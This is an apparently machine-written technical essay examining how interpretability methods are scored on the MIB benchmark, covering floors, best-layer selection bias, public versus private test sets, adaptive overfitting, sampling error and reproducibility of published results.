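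PLOT finds locations without training a subspace. It records how the output responds to a change in each causal variable and to an interchange at each candidate location. It then pairs variables with locations by optimal transport, a technique for matching two collections with the smallest total mismatch. Chang and colleagues first tested it on the four-object task that Geiger and colleagues had used, in a network with three layers of 16 units. On average over ten runs, PLOT scored about 99 percent on the sensitivity sets and 99 to 100 on the invariance sets, and DAS did slightly better on both. The separate scores rule out either method having succeeded by doing nothing, but they reveal no weakness that an average would have missed, because both methods are almost perfect on this task.

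The second experiment used a small recurrent network that adds four-bit binary numbers. Its single reported score gives sensitivity and invariance equal weight. Changing a carry always flips the next digit of the sum, so doing nothing scores 0 on sensitivity and 100 on invariance, which puts the floor at exactly 50. The weakest version of PLOT scored 76.7 percent and the strongest 93.6, or 53 and 87 when rescaled so that the floor is 0 and a perfect score is 100. DAS scored 99.1 before rescaling.

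Without equal weights, the floor would have depended on how the pairs were built. Each base sum has 26 counterfactuals, including three designed to change the first carry and seven designed to change the third. Other counterfactuals can change those carries too, but a pooled score would probably still have had a different floor for each carry.

Muratore and Mathis's results on MIB's own pairs better illustrate what the separation adds. They broke down the answer-position scores in Gemma-2, at the last token of layer 17, by kind of counterfactual. PSI averaged 90.2 percent, against 88.6 for a variant trained only on the model's top answer. The variant scored about 92 on the pairs that should change, against 90 for PSI, but only 81 on the pairs that should not, against 91 for PSI. An unmodified model would score 100 on the pairs that should not change, so both interventions made some errors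 there. There are only 35 of those pairs, though, so the ten-point difference amounts to three or four pairs.

### When copying everything already scores 100

Whole-state patching is a second reference point. Comparing a score with the floor shows whether the intervention does anything useful, and comparing it with whole-state patching shows whether selecting part of the vector works better than copying all of it.

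For the answer letter, whole-state patching leaves almost no room for improvement at the best layer. It scores 100 percent in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, on both the colour questions and the ARC questions, and 99 percent in Qwen-2.5. Even a featurizer that isolated the letter perfectly could do little or no better than patching the whole state. DAS in Gemma-2 scores slightly lower, with 97 percent on the colour questions and 94 percent on ARC. This doesn't show that DAS is worse at finding the letter, because the test at that layer doesn't require a method to separate the letter from anything else.

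The methods still differ in their average score across layers for this variable. On the colour questions in Gemma-2, whole-state patching scores 100 at its best layer but averages 61, while DAS scores 97 at its best layer and averages 95. Whole-state patching copies the entire vector, so it works in some layers but fails in those where the vector also contains information that the intervention should have left unchanged.

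The best-layer score is still useful for the answer position in the two larger models. In Gemma-2, for example, whole-state patching leaves 23 points to gain, and DAS gains 16 of them.

### What the mean over layers measures

A language model computes a variable at some depth and may stop using it later. Chang and colleagues looked for both multiple-choice variables at the last token in each of Gemma-2's 26 layers. In the run for which they list locations, DAS located the answer position best at layer 17 and the answer letter best at layer 20, while several other methods located the letter best at layer 23 or 24. The position comes before the letter, which matches the order of the two steps in the causal model.

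The entire vector at layer 17 also contains more information about the position than about the letter. Muratore and Mathis copied it in 44 pairs where the position and the letter predict different answers. The model gave the answer predicted by the position in 45.5 percent of these pairs and the answer predicted by the letter in 13.6 percent.

If a variable is present in only some layers, even a perfect method scores no more than the floor in the others. Suppose the answer position were present in 13 of Gemma-2's 26 layers. A perfect method would score 100 percent in those layers and 33 in the rest, for a mean of 67. Another method could get the same mean by scoring 67 in every layer, without isolating the variable well in any of them. Including layers without the variable also shrinks the differences between methods. A method that scored 80 in the 13 layers with the variable and 33 in the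 rest would have a mean of 57, only 10 points below the perfect method instead of 20.

The mean therefore depends partly on the language model. If one model computes the position a few layers earlier than another and keeps it available for more layers, the same method will get a higher mean in the first model. The mean is more useful for comparing methods within one model, where they are all tested on the same layers.

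MIB keeps only the best token position at each layer, so many layers where one position fails still score high. In Muratore and Mathis's results for PSI on multiple-choice questions, interventions work best at the correct option's letter in the early layers and at the last token in the late layers. At least one of the two works at most depths, so the mean is high. In the first layers, however, the vector at the letter's token probably contains little besides the letter itself. Changing the answer letter there is close to editing the prompt, and can work before the model has computed its answer. A mean of 95 for the letter is therefore not evidence that the model holds its computed answer in nearly every layer.

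On the city attributes, by contrast, PSI scores close to a random subspace at every layer, so its low mean does not come from averaging a few high-scoring layers with many low-scoring ones.

### Choosing the best layer on the test data

The published mean uses the maximum score over token positions, and the published best-layer score takes the maximum over layers as well. If researchers choose these sites using the same test data they report results on, some sites will be chosen because they scored well by chance, and the published numbers will be too high on average.

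A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose an intervention has a true accuracy of 50 percent at every layer and token position, and each site is tested on its own 122 pairs. Each measured accuracy would typically be off by about 4.5 points. The better of two positions would average about 52.6 percent, and the best of 26 layers at a single position about 59 percent. In practice, all sites share the same test pairs, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is probably smaller.

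The random-subspace baseline can also depend on whether scores are averaged across layers or taken at the best layer. For the answer position and the carry, the random control scores the same either way, because the intervention hardly ever changes an answer. For the letter on the colour questions, its score rises from 19 on average to 28 at the best layer in Gemma-2, from 16 to 31 in Llama-3.1 and from 7 to 18 in Qwen-2.5. This rise may come partly from luck and partly from real differences between layers. In either case, a best-layer score for the letter has to beat the random control's best-layer score, not its mean.

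MIB's released sample code does not show which data is used to make the choice, because the token-position script from the account amueller only defines the candidates. Muratore and Mathis follow MIB's selection procedure and run its evaluator, training at 52 to 96 combinations of layer and token position for each variable and model. They take the highest accuracy at each layer, then report the average and maximum of these accuracies across layers. They therefore choose the best layer using the same results they report, and do not confirm it on separate data.

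Chang and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing their pairs into three sets. They fit a method on the first, choose its layer and settings on the second, and score only the chosen version on the third. MIB's public multiple-choice dataset had only 210 rows, too few for this procedure, so they generated 10,000 new ones in the same format. Averaged over five runs, DAS scored 92 percent for the answer position in Gemma-2 and 87 percent for the letter, compared with MIB's best-layer figures of 93 and 97 percent. The ten-point gap for the letter can't be attributed to selection alone, because Chang and colleagues also used different questions and searched only the last token.

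## Public and private test sets

Choosing a layer by its score and then reporting that score makes a method look better than it is. Chang and colleagues avoided this by setting aside examples for the final score only. Similarly, MIB's organisers keep one test set private and publish another, on which anyone can score a method any number of times.

### How MIB divides its data

Arad and colleagues list these numbers of examples for the tasks in the causal-variable track:

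| Task | Training | Validation | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (colours) | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| ARC Easy | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,119 | 299 | 586 | 586 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Indirect object identification | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cities (RAVEL) | 100,000 | 16,000 | 1,000 | none listed |

A team trains its featurizer on the training examples and uses the validation examples to choose settings, such as the number of directions for DAS. It can download these two sets and the public test set from Hugging Face, but it must upload the trained featurizer to get a score on the private test set.

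Separate test data matters because a featurizer can have far more parameters than there are training examples. In Gemma-2, DAS with 16 directions learns 16 × 2,304 = 36,864 parameters. For the answer letter, it uses 1,152 directions, or about 2.7 million parameters, but the multiple-choice task has only 110 training questions. A high score on those questions would be weak evidence that the directions work on new ones.

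Arad and colleagues report a single test set of 1,000 examples for RAVEL but do not say whether it is public or private. If it is public, scores on the city attributes are not protected against tuning on the test data. This matters because the largest gains in the 2025 competition were on RAVEL. For the country variable in Llama-3.1, the better entry averaged 70 percent over layers, compared with 58 percent for DAS.

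### What differs between the two sets

For indirect object identification, the private test set contains names and direct objects (the thing being given, such as the apple in "John gave an apple to") that appear in neither the training data nor the public test set. A featurizer could do well on the public sentences by learning directions specific to "John" and "Mary", and these directions might fail on new names. The private score therefore also measures whether the featurizer generalises to new vocabulary.

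This makes a drop from the public to the private score harder to interpret. The team may have tuned its method too closely to the public sentences, or the featurizer may depend on familiar names even though the team never looked at the public test set. The scoring could also contribute if the organisers fitted the weights in this task's causal model using only public names. Those weights might suit the private names less well, and then even a perfect featurizer would have a larger error.

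Arad and colleagues describe no such restriction for the other tasks. For the addition task, the private set probably contains few new sums. Each number has at most two digits, so there are at most 10,000 different sums, counting 17+25 and 25+17 separately. The four sets together hold 41,320 addition examples, so many sums must occur more than once, perhaps with different counterfactual inputs. If the 34,400 training examples were random draws from 10,000 sums, they would include about 97 percent of the sums in the private set. The private score would then mostly measure performance on new pairings of familiar sums.

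The ARC questions in MIB's private test set may not be secret. The original 2018 ARC release has 2,376 Easy test questions and 1,172 Challenge ones, exactly twice the numbers in each of MIB's public and private sets, which strongly suggests that the organisers split the original test sets in half. If so, anyone could find the private questions by removing MIB's public half from the original test sets. The counterfactual inputs attached to those questions would still be unknown, although a team could construct similar ones from MIB's public examples.

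### Submitting to the private test set

A team uploads its featurizer and the accompanying files, then enters the address of these files on the leaderboard. The queue on Hugging Face shows the submission as "PREVALIDATION" until it passes an automatic check, then as "PENDING" until the organisers' system has run it on the private test set.

According to a copy of MIB's README, BlackboxNLP limits each user to two submissions a week to discourage "hill-climbing on the private test set". Hill-climbing means making small changes to a method, checking the score after each one, and keeping the changes that raise it. The limit is per user, so a team of five could submit ten times a week.

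The submission limit allowed one user about 22 submissions during the competition, which ran from 14 May to 1 August 2025, and would allow 104 over a full year. The causal-variable track received far fewer, since only one team entered, with two methods. Repeated submissions have probably done little damage to the private set so far.

The word "private" has a different meaning on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests. Kaggle usually divides its hidden test data into two parts. It scores every submission on the "public" part during the contest and shows the result on a leaderboard, then uses the "private" part once, for the final ranking. MIB's private set works like Kaggle's public part, because teams see a score after each submission and can adjust their methods in response. MIB has no test set that the organisers use only once.

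### Adaptive overfitting

A test set can become misleading even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a researcher tries ten versions of a featurizer on the public test set, keeps the best one, makes ten variants of it, and keeps the best of those. Each choice favours versions that happen to suit the prompts in that set. After many rounds, the final version's public score is higher than its score would be on new prompts. Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting because each new version depends on earlier test results.

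The problem is worse when methods depend on earlier results. If someone fixes k methods in advance and scores each on n independent examples, the largest error among the scores typically grows in proportion to √(log k / n). Going from 100 methods to 10,000 multiplies that error by only about 1.4. If each method can depend on earlier scores, the error can grow in proportion to √(k / n), so the same increase in methods can multiply it by 10, unless the score reaches its maximum first.

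Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the effect in *The reusable holdout*. They generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 attributes each, half for training and half for testing, and gave every example a random label, so no classifier could truly beat 50 percent accuracy. A simulated analyst then selected attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in the training and test data. With 500 attributes, the resulting classifier scored more than 60 percent on the test data. Their remedy, Thresholdout, compares each method's training and test scores. If the two are close, it reports only the training score. Otherwise it reports the test score with random noise added. So the analyst learns about the test data only when the training data is misleading, and the test set stays reliable for many more queries.

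Blum and Hardt (2015) applied the same reasoning to leaderboards in *The Ladder* and described an attack that needs no knowledge of the task. A contestant submits random answers to yes-or-no questions many times, keeps the submissions that score above 50 percent, and takes a majority vote among them for each question. Each kept submission is slightly better than chance on the test questions, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 100 random submissions on 50 questions, the vote would score about 79 percent on those questions and 50 percent on new ones. With 1,000 test questions, it would score only about 57 percent on them.

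Their proposed defence, the Ladder, shows a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old score, so the contestant cannot learn from small fluctuations. For MIB's multiple-choice task, with 50 questions, a margin large enough to exclude chance fluctuations would have to be several points, so the leaderboard would also hide many real improvements.

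Scores can leak more than this if they are very precise. Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, recovered the hidden labels of a cancer-screening contest from its scores. Log-loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the contestant assigned to the correct label. Suppose a contestant assigns "yes" a probability of 0.6 on one example and 0.8 on another. The two examples then contribute one of four totals:

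| Correct labels | Total of −ln p |
|---|---|
| yes, yes | 0.73 |
| no, yes | 1.14 |
| yes, no | 2.12 |
| no, no | 2.53 |

If the contestant knows how much the predictions on all other examples contribute to the score, they can work out both labels from a single score. Whitehill repeated the procedure on batches of examples until he had a perfect score, which put him fourth of 848 contestants in the contest's first stage.

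This attack does not carry over directly to MIB. Teams upload a featurizer instead of answers, and the secret part is the prompts, because anyone who had them could compute the predicted outputs from the causal model. Accuracy on 50 examples also has only 51 possible values. A team could in principle write a token-position script that ruins the intervention whenever a prompt contains a certain word, then use the drop in its score to estimate how many private prompts contain that word, but it would learn very little at two submissions a week.

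### How much overfitting researchers have found

The theory describes the worst case. In 2019, two large studies looked for adaptive overfitting in ordinary use and found little of it.

Image classification researchers had reused the same test images for years. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets, following the original collection procedures as closely as they could, and scored existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images rather than to overfitting. If researchers had tuned their models to the old images, the later models should have lost part of their lead on the new images. Instead, models that were better on the old images led by even more on the new ones, and the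 ranking stayed much the same.

Later work supported this for ImageNet. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop to how Recht and colleagues had matched the new images to the old ones. The matching used the share of human annotators who agreed with each image's label. With few annotators per image, some images got a high share by luck, so the selected images were harder than they seemed. Correcting for this left about 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop unexplained.

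The second study of 2019, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, covered more than 100 Kaggle competitions. It compared scores on the public test set, which contestants saw throughout a contest, with scores on the private test set, which Kaggle used once at the end. The two agreed closely in most competitions, even though contestants had submitted many times.

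One explanation is that competing models make similar mistakes. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, found that ImageNet models agree with one another far more often than their accuracies alone would imply. Testing 100 similar models is therefore less likely to produce a misleadingly high score by chance than testing 100 unrelated ones.

These findings are only partly reassuring for MIB. The standard ImageNet evaluation uses 50,000 images, a thousand times as many as MIB's public multiple-choice test set. Featurizers for the same variable probably make similar mistakes, especially if they are all variants of DAS, but nobody has measured this on MIB as Mania and colleagues did for ImageNet.

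Hidden test data also does not stop a developer from trying many versions and reporting only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) documented this practice on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks language models by users' votes. The study identified 27 variants that Meta had tested there privately before releasing Llama 4. MIB's weekly limit slows such a search on the private set, but a researcher can try thousands of versions in a day on the public one. Readers of a paper that reports only public scores therefore have to trust that the researchers did not search this way.

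### Sampling error

Even without any reuse, a score on a small test set is imprecise. If a method's true accuracy is p and the test set has n independent examples, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured and true accuracy, is:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For a true accuracy of 80 percent, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points on 50 examples, 1.7 on ARC Challenge's 586, and 1.3 on 1,000. A method with that accuracy would often score anywhere from about 70 to 90 percent on the 50-example multiple-choice test.

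Choosing the best of several methods adds to the error. Suppose 100 methods all have a true accuracy of 80 percent and their errors are independent. On average, the highest score would be about 93 percent on 50 examples and 83 percent on 1,000. One user could make 100 submissions to the private set in about a year. Even with the 22 submissions possible during the competition, the highest score on 50 examples would be 10 points too high on average.

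A submission with several layers counts as only one towards the submission limit. If the organisers pick the layer with the best private score, luck in that choice raises private scores just as it does public ones. A team could prevent this by choosing one layer on the validation set and having the organisers report only that layer's score.

#### Why the examples are not independent

MIB tests each multiple-choice question with three kinds of counterfactual input, so 50 questions provide up to 150 pairs. These are less informative than 150 pairs from separate questions, because a method that fails on one pair may fail on the same question's other pairs for the same reason. For example, the language model might represent an unusual object poorly, or the token-position script might pick the wrong token in that question.

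Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size. If each question has m pairs and the results within a question have correlation ρ, the formula is:

effective sample size = (number of pairs) / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With m = 3 and ρ = 0.5, the 150 pairs are equivalent to 75 independent ones, and the standard error at 80 percent accuracy is 4.6 points. If the three results for a question always agreed, the effective size would be 50 and the standard error would be 5.7 points again. With no correlation, the standard error would be 3.3 points.

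Inputs can also overlap across questions. A city can occur in many RAVEL prompts, and a featurizer that gets Cairo's continent wrong in one will probably get it wrong in all of them. The 1,000 test examples could then provide little more information than one example per city. In the arithmetic task, errors may cluster by the 100 combinations of ones digits, which determine the carry. The figure of 1.3 points for 1,000 examples is therefore optimistic for both tasks.

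Correlation between the methods' errors, by contrast, reduces the selection problem and makes the ranking of methods more reliable. If the errors of the 100 equally good methods had a correlation of 0.9, the best would score about 4.5 points above their average on 50 examples, instead of 14. But all 100 scores could still be several points too high or too low together if the test happened to contain easy or hard questions.

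#### Comparing two methods on the same pairs

MIB tests every method on the same pairs, so a researcher can compare two methods pair by pair. Suppose method A scores 83 percent on 1,000 pairs and method B scores 80 percent. If each method had been tested on its own random sample of pairs, the difference would have a standard error of 1.7 points, and a three-point lead could easily be luck.

Now suppose both methods ran on the same pairs and gave different results on only 90, with A right on 60 and B right on 30. The other 910 pairs don't favour either method. If the methods were equally good, we would expect each to be right on about 45 of the 90, with a standard deviation of 4.7. This comparison, called a paired test, gives strong evidence that A is better, because 60 is more than three standard deviations above 45.

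A paired test helps less with only 50 questions. Even if method B never beat method A, A would need to win on at least six questions, a lead of 12 percentage points, to pass the usual 5 percent significance threshold. If A also lost some questions, it would need a larger lead. When each question has several pairs, the test should treat the question as the unit, for example by repeatedly drawing random sets of questions and recalculating the difference.

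By this standard, some of the differences in the 2025 competition are too small to interpret. For the answer position in Llama-3.1, the best entry scored 94 percent at its best layer and DAS scored 91, a gap of one or two questions on a test of 50. For the country variable in the same model, the scores at the best layer were 79 and 64, a gap much too large to be sampling error unless the 1,000 RAVEL examples come from very few cities.

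The size of the test sets also limits how well the private set can reveal overfitting. An overfitted method should score lower on the private set than on the public one, but both scores have sampling error. For a method with 80 percent accuracy, the difference between them has a standard error of 8 points on the multiple-choice task and 1.8 points on addition, so a method could score 8 points lower on the private multiple-choice questions by chance.

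### Inputs, variables, tasks and models

A benchmark can hold out more than prompts. MIB's private set holds out only the first item in this list:

- **Inputs:** new prompts for a known task, variable and model, such as further questions about coloured objects.
- **Variables:** a new variable in a known task, such as one of the digits in an addition problem.
- **Tasks:** a new behaviour with its own causal model, such as sorting a list.
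- **Models:** a language model that the method's developers have not worked with.

New inputs test whether a particular featurizer works beyond the prompts used to train and select it, but not whether the same method would find another variable. This could be a problem for methods whose settings depend on the variable. In their baselines, Mueller and colleagues gave DAS far fewer directions for the carry than for the answer letter. A researcher studying a new variable would have to choose the number of directions without earlier results to go on, and a private set of addition prompts cannot show how well that choice would work.

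The private IOI inputs differ from the public ones a little more than in the other datasets because they use new vocabulary, but the variables and language models are the same. Huang and colleagues separated two kinds of new input when they originally tested methods on RAVEL, using unseen entities in one setting and unseen prompt templates in another.

Private prompts don't help detect errors that occur on every prompt. For example, a very flexible featurizer might compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the language model, and it would do this on private prompts as well as public ones.

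In the neighbouring field of causal discovery, *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) holds out whole causal systems, rather than new measurements from a familiar one. Causal discovery methods take a table of measurements and infer which quantities influence which others. The benchmark tests them on 1,200 structural causal models, which are sets of equations that generate data from known causes. Of these, 1,000 are synthetic, 100 are based on real-world processes and 100 are based on scientific formulas. Half of each group is public, and the rest is reserved for the leaderboard.

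Li and colleagues chose this design partly because some causal discovery methods now train on large collections of synthetic systems before they are tested. A good score may reflect overlap between those collections and the benchmark, and any test system that becomes public can end up in later training data. They plan to release the reserved systems in stages and to add new ones. The kind of held-out data also matters. In their results, no method was best on every group, and a method that beat most others on one group could rank in the middle on another. These differences would not have shown up in a private set drawn only from the synthetic group.

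MIB could not hold out a language model in the same way under its current submission format. A featurizer trained on Gemma-2 accepts vectors of 2,304 numbers, but Llama-3.1's vectors have 4,096, so the featurizer would not run on Llama-3.1. Even if two models had the same width, the directions learned in one would have no particular meaning in the other. To test a method on a hidden model, variable or task, the organisers would have to run the submitted training code themselves. This would take far more compute than scoring a finished featurizer, because they would have to train at dozens of combinations of layer and token position for each variable and model, as Muratore and Mathis did.

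The private score therefore measures one trained featurizer, and the procedure that produced it might usually do worse. Suppose that training starts from random directions and that the true accuracy of the resulting featurizers has a standard deviation of five points. A team that trains 20 of them and can identify the best will submit one that is about nine points better than average. It should also score about nine points above average on the private test set, because it really is better than the others. But a researcher who ran the same procedure once on the same task should expect a score about nine points lower.

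## Reproducing published scores

Only the organisers hold the examples in MIB's private test set, so nobody else can repeat a score measured on it. Anyone can repeat a public score, at least in principle, by downloading the data and the evaluation code. Muratore and Mathis did this on a large scale, comparing PSI with the published baselines in 1,188 training runs, which they scored with a fixed version of MIB's evaluator. The whole project took about 200 GPU hours. Their appendices record which published numbers they could and could not match.

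### Scores that depend on the organisers

An outsider who doubts a private score can upload the same files again and see whether the server returns the same number. This would catch a copying mistake but not an error in the evaluator, which would produce the same wrong number again. If the organisers change the server, by fixing a bug or altering the filter, new entries are not comparable with old ones until someone scores the old files again.

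The leaderboard has had few causal-variable results to compare with. Arad and colleagues wrote after the 2025 competition that the leaderboard would stay open for both tracks. The competition had two causal-variable methods, both extensions of DAS. Of the 14 combinations of variable and model in the published results, one method has scores for six and the other for seven, and neither has any for Gemma-2.

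At least one of these scores is missing from the leaderboard. For the carry in Llama-3.1, Arad and colleagues list an entry that scored 53 percent on average across layers and 65 percent at the best layer. When Muratore and Mathis checked the leaderboard in 2026, it had no entry for addition. Neither group explains why it is missing. The organisers may have scored the entry separately or removed it later. Either way, readers have only the printed table. If the entry's files are still public, an outsider could at least score them on the public test set.

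### Which test set a number comes from

Arad and colleagues state that all their circuit results come from the private test sets. They don't name a test set for the causal-variable results, and Mueller and colleagues don't name one beside their causal-variable baselines either. Arad and colleagues reprinted those baselines unchanged from the latest preprint of the MIB paper and listed the competition entries below them.

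The competition's table of circuit scores is labelled private, but its baseline scores may come from the public sets. Six baselines appear in both this table and the conference version of the MIB paper, and all 64 of their scores are identical to two decimals. The private set for indirect object identification has names and objects that the public set lacks, so evaluating the baselines again on different data would almost certainly have changed some digits. Either Mueller and colleagues had already used the private sets for the scores in the MIB paper, or Arad and colleagues copied public scores into the table labelled private.

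Mueller and colleagues may also have scored the causal-variable baselines on either the public or the private test sets. If they used the public sets and the organisers scored the competition entries on the private ones, the methods were tested on different questions, and one could lead because its set was easier.

The small gains on multiple choice are unreliable, especially if the scores being compared come from different test sets, but the gains on cities are large enough to hold either way. The better entry's three-point lead over DAS for the answer position in Llama-3.1 was already too small to interpret, and with two different sets of 50 questions its standard error would be about five points. The 15-point lead for the country variable would have a standard error of only about two points, and the city attributes seem to have a single test set anyway.

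Whole-state patching could settle the question with little compute. It involves no training, so the same code, model and test pairs should give the same score every time. Someone could run it on the public sets at every layer and compare the results with the 28 published numbers, an average and a best-layer score for each of the 14 combinations. If nearly all of them matched, the baselines would have to be public scores, because different questions would produce only a few matches by chance. Muratore and Mathis report one related figure, 75.3 percent for the answer position at layer 17 of Gemma-2, but it can't be checked against the published best-layer score of 77 because it covers all 150 test pairs, including those that MIB's filter removes.

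Muratore and Mathis almost certainly computed their own PSI scores on the public test set. They don't name a split and refer only to "the public MIB dataset", but the private examples can't be downloaded. Their 150 multiple-choice pairs are also consistent with the public set of 50 questions with three counterfactual inputs each. They copied most of the baselines from a table with no split label, so PSI's results have the same problem as the competition entries.

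They reproduced the preprint's addition results from the released code, presumably on public data. This is only weak evidence that the baseline scores came from public data, because two sets of 1,000 similar sums should give nearly the same score.

### Two versions of the addition results

The MIB paper has two versions with different scores. Mueller and colleagues published it in the proceedings of a machine-learning conference in July 2025, and the latest preprint dates from June. According to Muratore and Mathis, the published scores differ from the preprint's only for the carry in Gemma-2. The table below gives the scores from both versions, with the mean over layers first and the best layer's score in parentheses.

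| Method | Gemma-2, proceedings | Gemma-2, latest preprint | Llama-3.1, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 56 (69) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| DBM | 42 (56) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| DBM on PCA | 39 (56) | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
| DBM on SAE | 42 (56) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
| Whole-state patching | 27 (34) | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |

The two versions support very different conclusions about Gemma-2. When scores are rescaled from the random-subspace floor, the mean for DAS in Gemma-2 is 41 in the proceedings and 7 in the preprint. The mean in Llama-3.1 is 38, so someone who read only the proceedings would think that DAS finds the carry about equally well in both models. Mueller and colleagues also treat the two models alike in the text of the proceedings, writing that both show "only faint signs of success".

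The general findings also change slightly. DAS has the highest mean in 13 of the 14 combinations in the preprint and in all 14 in the proceedings. At the best layer, it has the sole highest score in nine combinations in the preprint and ten in the proceedings. On this variable, SAE features are one point behind ordinary coordinates in the mean and one point ahead at the best layer in the preprint, but the two tie on both measures in the proceedings.

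The preprint's figures have better support because they are the ones Muratore and Mathis could reproduce from the released code. Arad and colleagues also use them. Publication dates would mislead a reader, because the proceedings came out later and people usually treat the conference version of a paper as final.

Muratore and Mathis do not explain the difference. The mean score fell by 25 points for DAS and by 7 to 10 for the three masking methods, but rose by two for whole-state patching. If the proceedings had used a more lenient scoring rule, whole-state patching should have scored higher there too. The difference therefore probably arose in training, which whole-state patching doesn't need. It is also confined to Gemma-2, whose tokenizer gives every digit its own token. Mueller and colleagues left Gemma-2 out of the arithmetic task in the circuit track for that reason. A mistake in how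 the training code handled answers of several tokens could affect Gemma-2 but not Llama-3.1. This is a guess that only the organisers' records could confirm.

Answers of several tokens are harder to score. MIB's evaluator lets the model generate its answer freely after the intervention and checks for the predicted sum. Muratore and Mathis also tried a narrower rule, which checks only whether the model assigns the predicted sum a higher probability than the same sum with the carry changed. At layer 19 of Gemma-2, the same PSI subspace scored 46.3 percent under MIB's rule and 71.3 percent under the narrower one. In many cases, then, the intervention made the predicted sum more probable than the alternative, but the model generated a number that was neither of the two. Two groups could test the same subspace on the same pairs and publish scores 25 points apart because they used different scoring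 rules.

### When the description and the code disagree

A paper's wording can also mislead a researcher who tries to rebuild its benchmark. In the proceedings, Mueller and colleagues write that half of the addition pairs use counterfactuals that "do not change the carry-the-one variable". Their example pairs 17+75 with 11+71, where the carry goes from 1 to 0, and they add that these pairs always require a change in the output. The quoted phrase must be a slip. A researcher who followed it would build pairs on which an intervention with no effect is always right. With the random pairs included, the floor would be about 75 percent instead of 25.

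The multiple-choice task has a smaller discrepancy. Mueller and colleagues write that they intervene at two token positions, the last token and the letter of the correct option. Muratore and Mathis count three positions in the benchmark's definition of the task. MIB keeps the best position at each layer, so a third candidate can raise a score but not lower it. A rerun with only the two positions Mueller and colleagues describe might score below the published figure even if everything else were the same.

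A model's name can also be ambiguous. "Llama-3.1" in the results tables refers to Meta's instruction-tuned version, which the benchmark specifies. The base model has the same size and architecture, so a featurizer would run on it without an error, but its hidden vectors and answers would be different.

The code is the better guide in these cases, but it can also contain errors that every rerun repeats. Tanyel and Ayvaz reported in 2026 that the released code for CausalGym, the 2024 benchmark on English grammar, swaps token positions, and that this affects 19 of its 29 tasks. An interchange intervention copies from one position and writes to another. If the code swaps these two, the error is harmless whenever the relevant word has the same position in both sentences, which would explain why ten tasks are unaffected. When the positions differ, the intervention would involve the wrong word.

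If the published CausalGym scores came from the released code, anyone who ran that code would get matching numbers and think they had reproduced the result. Matching numbers show that a score is repeatable, but not that the experiment did what the paper describes. Checking that requires looking at individual interventions, for example by printing the tokens the code selects in a few dozen prompts. The same check would reveal the fault in MIB's sample script, which can mistake the article "A" in "A box is brown" for an option letter.

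### Repeated runs

Training a featurizer involves chance. DAS starts from random directions, and PSI also pairs its training prompts at random. A number called the seed determines these choices, so two runs with different seeds produce different featurizers and scores.

The published MIB baselines come from a single seed, and Muratore and Mathis also used one seed for their main results. They repeated the experiment with three seeds at one site, the answer position at the last token of layer 17 in Gemma-2, where the scores had a standard deviation of 0.9 points. This is close to the smallest possible change in the score. MIB averages the scores of three groups of 50, 35 and 37 pairs, so one more or one fewer correct pair changes the average by 0.7 to 1.0 points.

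With a standard deviation of 0.9 points per run, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. Excluding the city attributes, where DAS always leads, Muratore and Mathis compare PSI with DAS at the best layer in 12 combinations of variable and model. PSI leads in seven, ties in three and trails in two. Both deficits and three of the leads are only one or two points, so they could come from the seed alone. PSI's leads of eight points for the answer position on ARC in Llama-3.1 and 11 points for the carry in Gemma-2 are too large to come from the seed alone.

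The figure of 0.9 comes from only three runs, so the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to almost 6 points. The standard deviation also varies from case to case, so one researcher's error bar is a poor substitute for repeating the run in question. When Muratore and Mathis trained PSI in Qwen-2.5 on all prompts, including those that the model answers wrongly, the standard deviation over three seeds was 3.0 points. For the carry in Gemma-2, it was between 0.1 and 0.2.

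Scores averaged over layers depend less on this kind of luck than best-layer scores do, because each layer requires a separate training run and good and bad results partly cancel out in the average.

The clearest failure to reproduce a published score is for DAS on indirect object identification. MIB scores this task by squared error, so lower is better. The published errors for DAS are 2.20 on the position signal and 2.08 on the token signal. Muratore and Mathis ran DAS through the same evaluator and got 2.27 and 2.93. Their position error is close to the published one, but their token error is 41 percent higher.

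DAS is the best of the four baselines on the token signal according to its published figure, but with the rerun figure it would be the worst, behind even whole-state patching at 2.82. The ranking with the rerun isn't fair, since nobody reran the two masking methods, whose published errors are 2.35 and 2.33. PSI's error of 3.26 is 1.18 above the published figure for DAS but only 0.33 above the rerun, so most of the apparent gap between the two methods depends on a number that an outside group could not reproduce.

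### Unequal training budgets

A new method can also beat a published baseline because its developers trained it for longer or on more data. Muratore and Mathis acknowledge that the published baselines in their comparison had fewer training updates than their own method and used only MIB's prepared pairs.

The difference in training is easy to overlook because PSI and the baselines made the same number of passes over their training data, 32 for the multiple-choice task. MIB has 251 prepared training pairs for Gemma-2 after filtering, so 32 passes come to 8,032 examples. PSI needs no prepared pairs and can use all 383 training prompts that the model answers correctly, so its 32 passes come to 12,256 examples, about 50 percent more.

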